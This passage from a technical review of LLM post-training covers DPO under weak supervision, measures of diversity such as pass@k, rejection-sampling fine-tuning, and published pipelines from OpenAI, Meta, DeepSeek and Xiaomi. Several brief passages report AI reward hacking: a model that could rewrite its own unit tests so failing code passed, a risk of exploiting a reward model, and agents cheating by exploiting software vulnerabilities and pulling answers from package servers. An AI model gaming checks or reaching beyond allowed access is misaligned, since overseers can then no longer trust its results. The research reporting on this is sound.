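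Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to over-optimization. On the mathematics task, a low $\beta$, which only weakly restrains the model, worked best when the comparisons were always correct but made the model worse when they were unreliable. Only a high $\beta$ avoided this harm, but it kept the model too close to an SFT model that had already learned the supervisor's mistakes. ILR avoids this problem by starting again from the pretrained model, so it can move far from the flawed SFT model without optimizing more strongly on the same noisy preferences.

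The results with reliable feedback support this account. When a judge with access to the correct answers made the comparisons, DPO improved both students trained on flawed demonstrations and those trained only on correct ones. Reliable comparisons also helped ILR, whose demonstrations eventually became about as accurate as the output of a model trained on correct answers. DPO's failure therefore depended on label quality. The noise-tolerant losses probably failed because they are designed for random mistakes, whereas a weak supervisor makes systematic ones.

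Ye and colleagues say that ILR improves the dataset if the supervisor chooses correctly more than half the time, but that threshold is exact only if the new answers are as accurate as the demonstrations. If 60% of the demonstrations are correct and only 50% of the new answers are, the supervisor must choose correctly more than 60% of the time.

They then replaced the small models with online workers, who had only one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. One worker explained the machine learning method "random forest" as a forest missing from maps. Another worker later chose the student's correct explanation, which replaced the first worker's. A 70-billion-parameter student improved quickly over two rounds of ILR. With a low $\beta$, DPO gained at first and then levelled off, and with a high $\beta$ it gained slowly.

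DPO did better here than with the small-model supervisors, probably because people can compare everyday answers fairly well even in a hurry. Part of ILR's advantage may come from length, since the rushed demonstrations were short and GPT-4o judged the results. The workers compared DPO answers only from models trained at $\beta = 0.1$, so models at other settings were trained on answers they had not generated. Ye and colleagues did not test PPO, which might respond differently to this noise.

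## Measurements of diversity and mode coverage

If a prompt has two good answers, a model that always gives the first has the same error rate as a model that gives both. The difference matters to someone who wants ten story ideas, or who will try a hundred proofs and needs only one to work. Researchers often call this quality coverage, but they use the word for four different things:

- how many different correct solutions a model produces for one problem
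- how many styles or opinions appear in its answers to open-ended prompts
- how many hard prompts yield at least one sample worth keeping for training
- how many groups of people, with different tastes, get answers they like

Training can improve one measure of diversity or coverage and harm another. For example, repeated rounds of sampling can add harder prompts to the training set while the model loses all but one way of solving the easier ones.

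### Pass@k

For mathematics and programming, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Researchers draw $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. If two of eight answers are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%.

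Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@$k$ with a large $k$ tests whether the model can solve a problem at all. A model that always solves 70 of 100 problems and never solves the others scores 70% at every $k$. A model that has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each try scores 5% at pass@1 but 96% at pass@64.

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. On a question with five options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 97%. Pass@k also doesn't count distinct solutions, so a model that recites one memorized proof for each theorem scores 100% at every $k$.

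### Entropy, wording and meaning

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its choices. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, and $e^H$ is the number of equally common options that would have the same entropy. For example, if a model gives two answers in a ratio of two to one, $e^H$ is about 1.9. The entropy depends on what the researcher treats as an option. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in whole answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

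*Open CDLM* (2026) gives an extreme example of how entropy can mislead. It replaced a set of 512 texts with 512 copies of one carefully chosen text. The average entropy of the words within each text rose slightly, from 4.28 to 4.42. Perplexity, which is low when another model predicts a text well, fell from 26.0 to 2.5. Both changes look like improvements. MAUVE, a score that compares whole collections of texts, did reflect the collapse, falling from 0.96 to 0.004. Counting exact duplicates would also detect these copies, but it misses copies with small differences. When the researchers repeated 64 texts and added a different number to the end of each copy, the duplicate rate was zero.

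Counts of distinct words and counts of distinct approaches can move in opposite directions. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), SFT on human comments about essays widened the range of rhetorical moves in a model's feedback but reduced the variety of its words. The model relied on stock lines such as "Why is this relevant?", and 41.5% of its comments contained questions, compared with 27% of the human comments it was trained on.

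To compare the meanings of answers, researchers usually convert each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model and measure the distances between the lists. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) points out that the choice of embedding model determines what counts as diverse. The paper recommends first checking whether the model separates pairs of texts that differ only in the respect that matters.

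Wrong answers add variety, so diversity may fall just because a model makes fewer mistakes. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) tested this with image generators. After reinforcement learning, the average distance between images for the same prompt fell by 33%. Among correct images it fell by 29%, so in this case fewer mistakes explained little of the drop in diversity.

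### SFT, best-of-n and PPO in 2023

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of SFT, best-of-$n$ and PPO on summarization and instruction following. It used several measures of diversity in wording and meaning, and GPT-4 judged quality in place of people. PPO generalized better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs, especially those very different from the training data, but its answers to any one prompt were much less varied.

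Kirk and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on the best of several sampled answers, although people often cite this result as evidence that imitation preserves diversity. Their SFT models learned from fixed target answers rather than selected samples of their own, and they applied best-of-$n$ selection at answer time. SFT also reduces diversity. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a review, cites evidence that diversity falls at each successive stage, from SFT to preference optimization.

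### One attempt against many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning against a checker. The trained models did better at pass@1, but as the number of attempts $k$ grew, the base models caught up and eventually solved more problems. The trained models' solutions were already likely under the base model, so training seemed to make existing solutions more common rather than add new ones. Chaudhry's GRPO models likewise solved no more puzzles than the untrained model when each had 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues studied models and training runs from early 2025, so their results can't establish a limit on what longer or better reinforcement learning might find.

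*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, December 2025) attributes the loss of diversity to how training approaches its target distribution. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a perfect filter, the target contains only correct answers, in their original proportions. The paper proves that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has nearly the same target when the KL penalty is weak, so the target preserves variety under both methods. But rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL, which favours breadth, while reinforcement learning minimizes the backward KL, which favours a few safe answers.

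The researchers' own method, α-DPG, has a setting $\alpha$ that gives the forward KL at 0 and approaches the backward KL as it nears 1. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, where software checks the whole argument, so a model cannot pass by guessing the answer. Each resulting model made 256 attempts at each of 200 new theorems. The last column gives the entropy of the tactics, the commands that move a proof forward.

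| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |
| GRPO with extra weight on unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 2.13 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 2.04 |
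| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |

GRPO raised the score by 15 points with one attempt but lowered it by 5.5 points with 256, and the starting model had overtaken it by $k = 16$ attempts. Entropy fell by the equivalent of going from about 17 equally common tactics to about five. On one theorem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. Many theorems of medium difficulty became easy after GRPO, but others became unsolvable within the same number of attempts, though only three did when α was 0.25.

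GRPO with extra weight on unlikely proofs kept nearly all the starting model's coverage and most of GRPO's accuracy, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to lose this much coverage to improve accuracy. Half a point at pass@256 is a single theorem, so small differences between neighbouring rows are unreliable. Kruszewski and colleagues did not run rejection-sampling fine-tuning itself. The closest row is α = 0, which also uses forward KL but draws new samples from the current model.

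*Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) tested the two divergences when training a student model on the logged answers of expert models. On competition mathematics, the forward KL did best from pass@8 upward, reaching 87.8% at pass@32 against 86.9% for the paper's main method. The forward KL did not have this lead on database queries. Plain SFT on the logs scored below the main method at pass@32, so a loss that favours breadth does not guarantee the best coverage.

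### DPO against copying on hard sums

*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of copying (SFT) with preference-style training (DPO). The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on chains of additions and subtractions, with six to ten terms of six to ten digits each. For one test, they used only hard problems, which the model had solved at most twice in eight tries. They used all the correct answers for SFT and pairs of one correct and one wrong answer for DPO, choosing the pairs either at random or by the model's own judgments of quality.

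A fourth method, σ-RRHF, adds a ranking loss to SFT on the answer the model judged best. The ranking loss penalizes the model for giving a worse answer a higher probability per token than a better one, and the penalty grows with the judged gap in quality. Every model then answered each of 200 new sums eight times.

| Training on hard sums | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 51.5% |
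| SFT on all correct answers | 30.2% | 73.0% |
| DPO, random pairs | 29.6% | 60.5% |
| DPO, self-judged pairs | 34.9% | 62.0% |
| σ-RRHF, self-judged | 39.8% | 77.5% |

DPO with self-judged pairs beat SFT by 4.8 points at pass@1 but trailed it by 11 at pass@8. The judge can't account for DPO's lower coverage, because in the row with random pairs, DPO and SFT used the same checker and had almost the same pass@1, yet DPO scored 12.5 points lower at pass@8. DPO still solved more sums in eight attempts than the untrained model did, so it increased coverage, but by less than SFT.

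The success of σ-RRHF is weak evidence for learning from rankings, because adding the ranking loss to SFT on the top answer improved pass@1 by at most 1.1 points and pass@8 by at most 1.5. SFT on the judge's top answer alone must therefore have reached a pass@8 of about 76%, slightly above the 73% for SFT on every correct answer. Without the SFT term, σ-RRHF scored 6.7% at pass@1 and 28.0% at pass@8, far worse than with no training.

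This is evidence that keeping one answer per prompt doesn't always reduce coverage. The evidence is limited because a chain of sums has few truly different solutions and pass@8 doesn't count them.

### When the judge is poor

Hiss and colleagues focused their main experiments on questions the model already answered correctly in all eight tries. A checker can't distinguish such answers, so the researchers ranked the answers by quality in two ways. Either the model compared its own answers in pairs, or the researchers preferred answers with low average token entropy, meaning the model was confident at each step. DPO then trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers.

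On chains of sums, SFT on these easy questions raised pass@1 on the test from 10.6% to 19.4%. Self-judged DPO reached 14.0%, while σ-RRHF with the entropy ranking reached 29.3% and a pass@8 of 61.8%. When the training sums were easier still, DPO needed an unusually strong KL penalty. Its pass@1 was 13.6% at $\beta = 5$ but 5.1% at the common setting of 0.1, about half the untrained model's accuracy.

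The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,302 GSM8K questions that the model always solved. The untrained model scored 67.8% on the test, and the SFT model scored 68.1%.

| Source of the ranking | DPO, pass@1 | σ-RRHF, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, a stronger model | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Low token entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model itself | 69.3% | 55.4% |

On GSM8K, the model's rankings of its own answers correlated at −0.20 with those of the stronger judge, so σ-RRHF often trained the model toward the worse of two correct answers. Its performance fell more than DPO's, plausibly because σ-RRHF fits the whole ranking while DPO uses only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. Training on these rankings made the model much less reliable, but pass@8 fell only from 93.3% to 92.6% in the worst case, so the model could still usually find a correct solution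 within eight tries.

The entropy ranking lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 82.1% with an instruction-tuned version of the model. Instruction tuning had already made the model's answers low in entropy, so lowering entropy further probably over-optimized the measure.

### Training for several ways to succeed

In tasks with many steps, a model with only one strategy has no alternative when something blocks it. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed both the data and the loss so that the model would keep several strategies. To collect the data, they returned to a point in the middle of a successful run and asked a much larger expert model for different actions. The expert then played each alternative to the end to see whether it succeeded.

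For a pair with one success and one failure, the training loss then works like DPO. If both actions succeed, ordinary preference data would require labelling one of them the loser. This loss instead sets a target ratio between their probabilities, equal to the square root of their ratio under the starting model. If the starting model favours one successful action by two to one, the target is about 1.4 to one.

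The tests covered two text-based games and a simulated online shop. The diversity score is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

| Training | Success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (the start) | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO, sampled at temperature 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| Diversity optimization | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO was slightly more successful than its starting model but less varied. Raising its temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 restored the variety but lowered its success by one point, leaving it nine points behind the new method. When the researchers replaced one action midway through a successful run in one of the games, the new method's model still finished the task 75% of the time, compared with 70% for DPO.

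Ko and colleagues also ran SFT on the successful branches alone. On the two games, the resulting models had a diversity score of 0.44 with the same number of training steps and 0.47 with seven times as much exposure to the data, compared with 0.50 for the new method. They kept much of the variety but succeeded less often, at 64% to 72% compared with 96% for the new method. Their success rate was also lower than the 86% average of the SFT model that the other methods started from, so they are a weak test of how well imitation can work.

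### Familiar text and majority tastes

Preference labels can narrow a model before any choice of algorithm. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators tend to prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. One can represent this by adding $\tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to an answer's true quality $r$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the taste for the familiar. The target of preference training becomes

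$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\tau/\beta}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent makes common answers more common. In the earlier example, good answer A was twice as likely as good answer B. If the two are equally good and $\tau$ equals $\beta$, A becomes four times as likely as B.

Fine-tuning on the top answer has the same problem if the same judge chooses it. A reward model that even slightly favors familiar answers will rank A above B every time, so B is chosen only when A is missing from the samples. A checker doesn't favor familiar answers, and a filter that keeps every correct answer leaves the ratio at two to one.

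A similar effect works against minority tastes. Suppose the starting model writes in two styles equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gives the first style 98% of the time. Ko and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found this kind of amplification in preference training with a KL penalty. Best-of-16 with the same reward model would be even more extreme. If individual people instead pick the better of two samples and the developer runs SFT on their picks, the first style rises only to 55%. The amplification in this example comes from the reward model, which reduces a split population to one ranking.

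### How copying loses rare answers

SFT can lose variety because a small training set misses rare answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT has no built-in bias toward less varied outputs. Depending on the model and dataset, outputs could be more or less varied than the target data, and training on more examples brought them closer to the target in both cases. This suggests that the variety of outputs after rejection sampling depends on how varied the kept answers are.

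Keeping only the top answer can quickly reduce that variety. Suppose the earlier model gives A 20% of the time, B 10% and errors otherwise, and the judge ranks A above B. If the developer draws eight answers per prompt, B makes up 33% of the training data when every correct answer is kept, but 12% when only the top correct answer is kept. In a second round, B would be kept only if all eight draws were B, which happens less than once in ten million prompts.

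Chance alone reduces a model's diversity, even when the judge favours no correct answer over another. Suppose the developer keeps $m$ correct answers per prompt and the trained model reproduces their proportions exactly. Each round then multiplies the probability that two correct answers differ by $1 - 1/m$ on average. With ten answers kept, 59% of the original diversity remains after five rounds, and with 50 kept, 90% remains. With one answer kept, none remains after the first round. Real models learn across prompts, which softens the effect and may be why training on a single favourite answer did no visible harm on the sums.

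Diversity also fell under repeated training with methods somewhat different from expert iteration. *SPECTRUM* (2026) trained models on their own unfiltered programs for five rounds. Pass@1 rose while the variety of correct programs shrank. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews a method in which a copy of the model, given the reference solution, guides the original. It cites a result on Qwen3-8B in which pass@1 rose from 71.9% to 73.4% while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. For open-ended text, *No Model Required* (2026) cites an experiment that tracked vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning over successive rounds. Variety in sentence structure declined fastest, and creative tasks were affected most.

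Repeated rounds can still bring more prompts into training and so reduce the skew toward easy prompts seen in Chaudhry's puzzles. This is possible because the chance of sampling a good answer changes as the model learns, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes. In a small study, *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the model's samples covered 37% of 7,500 mathematics problems in the first round and 56% in the fourth. Coverage stayed at 56% in the fifth round because the remaining problems were too hard.

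### Remedies

One remedy is to keep showing the model correct solutions it found earlier. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) added such replay to a variant of GRPO, and pass@32 rose on all six mathematics benchmarks. Majority-vote accuracy changed much less, so replay mainly made less common correct answers available again. On the four benchmarks used for comparison, MaxRL, which gives more weight to successes on problems the model rarely solves, kept pass@32 close to the base model's level without replay. Replay improved on MaxRL only when the checker could distinguish between different correct solutions. Otherwise, the stored examples included just one kind of solution per problem.

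SFT can also increase diversity directly. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), the model writes several solutions in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context, so each new one tends to differ from them. Fine-tuning on these solutions then makes independent samples more varied. The method needs no reward and improved both coverage and diversity on three programming benchmarks.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes Diverse Preference Optimization, a preference-training method that chooses pairs by rarity as well as quality. Ko and colleagues tested two versions of it on their games and shopping tasks. The versions had diversity scores of 0.32 and 0.33, barely above DPO's 0.31 and below the SFT model's 0.36.

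Prompting can recover some variety without training. In verbalized sampling, the model is prompted to list several answers with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues report that this gives 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as an ordinary prompt. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) searched for a set of system prompts that work well together. On a five-point scale, an AI judge's average diversity rating rose from 1.92 to 3.43, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30.

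A developer can also sample many answers and select a varied subset, but the subset can only include answers the model wrote. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* tested this on ambiguous questions. The sampled answers covered on average at most 42% of the valid interpretations, and the selected subsets covered only about half of those.

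## What developers report about their training pipelines

Companies that release models usually combine training the model to copy good answers with preference training or reinforcement learning, and many publish accounts of their training. These accounts are good evidence that a step works at scale and that the company thought it worth including, but weak evidence of how much the step contributed, because successive versions of a model tend to differ in data, reward model and training method all at once. Companies also have little reason to write up what failed.

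### FeedME and PPO at OpenAI

In 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models showing that it had trained several instruction-following models, including text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, with a procedure it called FeedME rather than with RLHF. FeedME was SFT on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. By contrast, OpenAI trained the later text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, and Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls it "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model".

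The second half of FeedME is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in which people judge each answer's overall quality. It keeps answers that meet a fixed standard rather than the best answer in each group. That standard is stricter than picking the better of two answers, and AlpacaFarm found that training on the better of two made the model worse.

The index also undercut a popular explanation for the loss of variety in model output. An essay on the forum LessWrong had attributed the narrow, repetitive output of text-davinci-002 to RLHF, and *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this after OpenAI revealed that the model had not been trained with PPO. Evidently a model can become repetitive after SFT alone. But OpenAI's definition of FeedME doesn't specify which models generated the top-rated samples, and if a preference-trained model generated some of them, text-davinci-002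 could have become repetitive by training on its output.

OpenAI warned that it trained each model on the best datasets available at the time, so even two models trained with the same method might have learned from different data. Differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may therefore come partly from their data, and not only from the switch from supervised fine-tuning to PPO.

### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

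*Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's training pipeline in detail. The company collected about 1.4 million human comparisons and trained two reward models on them, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then produced five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with a reward model choosing the answers. After that, it applied PPO to the rejection-sampled model before sampling again.

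Meta generated answers for rejection sampling with only the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on the same answers. PPO would not have allowed this because it trains each model on its own output.

Up to V3, Meta used only answers sampled from the previous version. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the pool, and reports that this solved the problem and improved performance considerably. Meta gives no figures, and it found the lost skill by reading outputs rather than with a benchmark, so other skills may have declined unnoticed.

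Repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring answers would explain the loss of rhyming ability if the reward model gave little credit for rhyme. Keeping the best answers from earlier rounds in the training data counters this, much as replaying earlier solutions preserved variety in the GRPO experiments.

Meta also found that after RLHF, the best temperature for sampling between 10 and 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3, and concluded that developers have to readjust the temperature as training proceeds. If a model needs such a high temperature to produce a better top answer, its answers at ordinary temperatures have probably become more uniform.

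The reward model was also much better at rejecting bad answers than at choosing among good ones. On Meta's own helpfulness data, it agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs where they judged one answer significantly better, but on only 55% of the pairs where they judged the difference negligible. Sampling more answers would therefore have produced more good candidates without making the choice among them much more reliable.

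Meta's charts show the chat model improving relative to ChatGPT from version to version. But each version also came with new comparison data and better reward models, so the charts don't show how much of the improvement came from PPO.

### Llama 3: selection, then DPO

A year later Meta had dropped PPO. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it ran six rounds of the following procedure:

1. Collect new human comparisons, mostly between answers from two different models.
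2. Train a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
3. Draw 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Run SFT on these answers, together with synthetic data for particular skills and a little human-curated data.
5. Run DPO, mainly on the most recent comparisons.

Meta also tried PPO, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Both methods contrast preferred answers with rejected ones, and both were applied after SFT on selected answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether DPO could have replaced the selection step, or whether selection could have replaced DPO.

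Meta added an SFT term on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2. This was partly to stop that answer's probability from falling, which the plain DPO loss allows. Meta also discarded pairs in which annotators had only a slight preference.

Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 score programming answers, with one point for correct code and one for style, and kept only answers that earned both. Meta reports that benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. It then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Chaudhry's puzzles showed the same skew toward easy prompts, but here it occurred in a production pipeline with a model as the judge.

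Meta also found that its smaller models improved a great deal when trained on code written by a larger one, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code did not help and could even hurt. Meta addressed this by running the code. The model wrote unit tests and revised any solution that failed, and Meta used only passing solutions in the SFT data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and later corrected. The model could change its tests as well as its code, so a passing solution was not necessarily correct.

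### DeepSeek-R1: selection between two rounds of reinforcement learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek centred the training described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on reinforcement learning. It trained the first model in the paper, R1-Zero, without SFT, running GRPO directly on a pretrained model with rewards for correct results and for the required format. R1-Zero became good at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

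To make R1, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of readable reasoning examples. DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero, kept the correct ones and had them rewritten in a more natural style.
2. GRPO on reasoning problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning answers from the stage-two model: DeepSeek sampled several per prompt and kept only the correct ones, after removing text that was hard to read. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from the training data of an older model, DeepSeek-V3.
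4. More reinforcement learning, with checkers for reasoning tasks and reward models for everything else.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage, which few developers do. AIME is a mathematics competition, Aider-Polyglot is a programming test, and SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Aider-Polyglot | SimpleQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
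| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 12.2% | 30.3% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| 1. First SFT | 59.0% | 6.7% | 17.8% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| 3. SFT on selected answers and general data | 78.1% | 44.8% | 24.9% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| 4. Final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 53.3% | 30.1% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

The effect of selection is hard to determine even with these figures. The largest gain in the third stage was 19 points on Aider-Polyglot, which DeepSeek attributes to the general and software-engineering data it added, not to the rejection-sampled reasoning. The gain on AIME was four points, or little more than one problem out of 30. Factual accuracy fell by three points and recovered in the last stage.

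That last stage raised the two scores based on a judge's preferences by 25 and 17 points, while mathematics scores barely changed. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model. Some of the gain may also come from similarity between training and test, since the reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged in Arena Hard's own prompt format. No person ranked those pairs, so the preferences used in this stage were largely those of DeepSeek-V3.

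According to Lambert, Alibaba followed the R1 recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi followed it for MiMo 7B.

### Specialist teachers in 2026

In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) observes that post-training recipes changed more in the last year than in the previous three. Developers now commonly train a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, programming or web search, and then merge them into one model.

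An early approach to merging domain experts into one model used rejection sampling. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained an expert for each domain with SFT and reinforcement learning, sampled answers from each expert, and trained the final model with SFT on the selected answers.

Xiaomi replaced that copying step in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Its method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, has the student model write its own answer to each prompt. The specialist for that domain then reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The token's advantage is

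$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is +1.39 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 2.5%, the advantage is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. A checker scores an answer as a whole, while this method scores every token, so it can penalize a bad step inside a good answer. By default, Xiaomi also adds the advantage from an ordinary reward.

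Nobody selects or ranks answers during the merge. The loss is the backward KL divergence, which could make the model's answers less varied, and this would not show up in accuracy scores.

Other developers adopted the method within months:

- DeepSeek merged more than ten teachers in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replacing a stage in which it had run reinforcement learning on all domains together. It compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, not just for the sampled token, which makes training more stable.
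- The developers of Solar Open 2 trained twelve specialists, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).
- *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists with the checker's rewards switched off, so the teachers alone guided the student.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 to the list, and Lambert includes OpenAI's latest GPT models.

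SFT on model-written answers still comes before reinforcement learning in these pipelines. Xiaomi began with millions of examples whose answers came from its own specialized models, and DeepSeek fine-tuned each V4 specialist before applying GRPO. It is harder to tell how strictly the developers filtered this data. The Solar report treats the composition of its early training data as out of scope, and the fact that a model wrote the answers doesn't show that anyone selected the best ones.

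### Two tests of the merging step

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained specialists from it in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They then merged the same specialists in different ways and measured how much of their improvement each method preserved.

| Method | Share of the specialists' gain kept | SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) |
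|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 35.8% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 33% | 39.6% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 82% | 45.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% | 48.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 94% | 50.4% |
| The specialists themselves | 100% | 51.2% |

The student trained by copying slightly exceeded the specialist at following instructions but kept only 65% of the gain in software engineering. One likely reason is that software tasks take many steps, and a student that has seen only the teacher's attempts gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Distillation instead trains the student on the situations its own attempts lead to.

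A later study, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), found a much smaller gap. Carefully tuned SFT averaged 32.1 across six benchmarks when run on rejection-sampled answers and 25.1 when run on the original data, while on-policy distillation averaged 32.6. Distillation was ahead in instruction following and slightly behind in mathematics and programming.

The seven-point gain reflects differences in teacher data and amount of training between the two SFT recipes, as well as rejection sampling. The researchers also chose the learning rates and number of passes using the same benchmarks they reported, which makes SFT look better than it is. Even so, a half-point deficit makes it doubtful that copying is inherently much worse here. Ma and colleagues' SFT baseline might have done better with more tuning or stricter selection.

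Distillation also loses some performance. In Xiaomi's results, the merged model matched or beat its best teacher in mathematics and competitive programming, but scored 45.4 on a web-search test where the teacher scored 51.7. Its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Xiaomi had trained the web-search teacher with SFT, not reinforcement learning, and by October such teachers were a regular part of its method. For open-ended tasks with no reliable reward, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training teachers by SFT on synthetic demonstrations.

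### The role left to human preference

Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 now look like a high point for open models. For V4, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that produce a single score. On tasks without a checker, the language model itself judges answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. The company reports better performance with only a small set of human annotations. Xiaomi similarly had a strong language model score answers against rubrics and reference answers when training MiMo-V2-Flash for helpfulness and safety.

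People still influence these models, but less often by ranking whole answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes collecting complaints and failures from employees who use the model at work, then building training tasks that reproduce them. Having a model grade answers against a rubric could reduce the errors that human raters overlook, because a rubric can score accuracy separately, which an overall preference cannot do. The outcome then also depends on what the judging model fails to notice.

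Checkers do not always prevent over-optimization. While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek often saw agents try to cheat, for example by exploiting recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or extracting answers from servers that host software packages.

DeepSeek credits essentially all of V4.1-Flash's improvement in post-training to better tasks, data and environments, and none to new algorithms. This fits the experiments in which the choice of judge and data mattered more than the loss. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because DeepSeek deliberately kept the algorithms standard, so almost any improvement had to come from the data.

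### Why developers select, fine-tune and then optimize

Meta, DeepSeek and Xiaomi all ran SFT on model-written answers before DPO or reinforcement learning. One good reason for this order is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, and SFT can make it produce rare correct answers more often. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) similarly describes SFT on reasoning traces as preparation for reinforcement learning.

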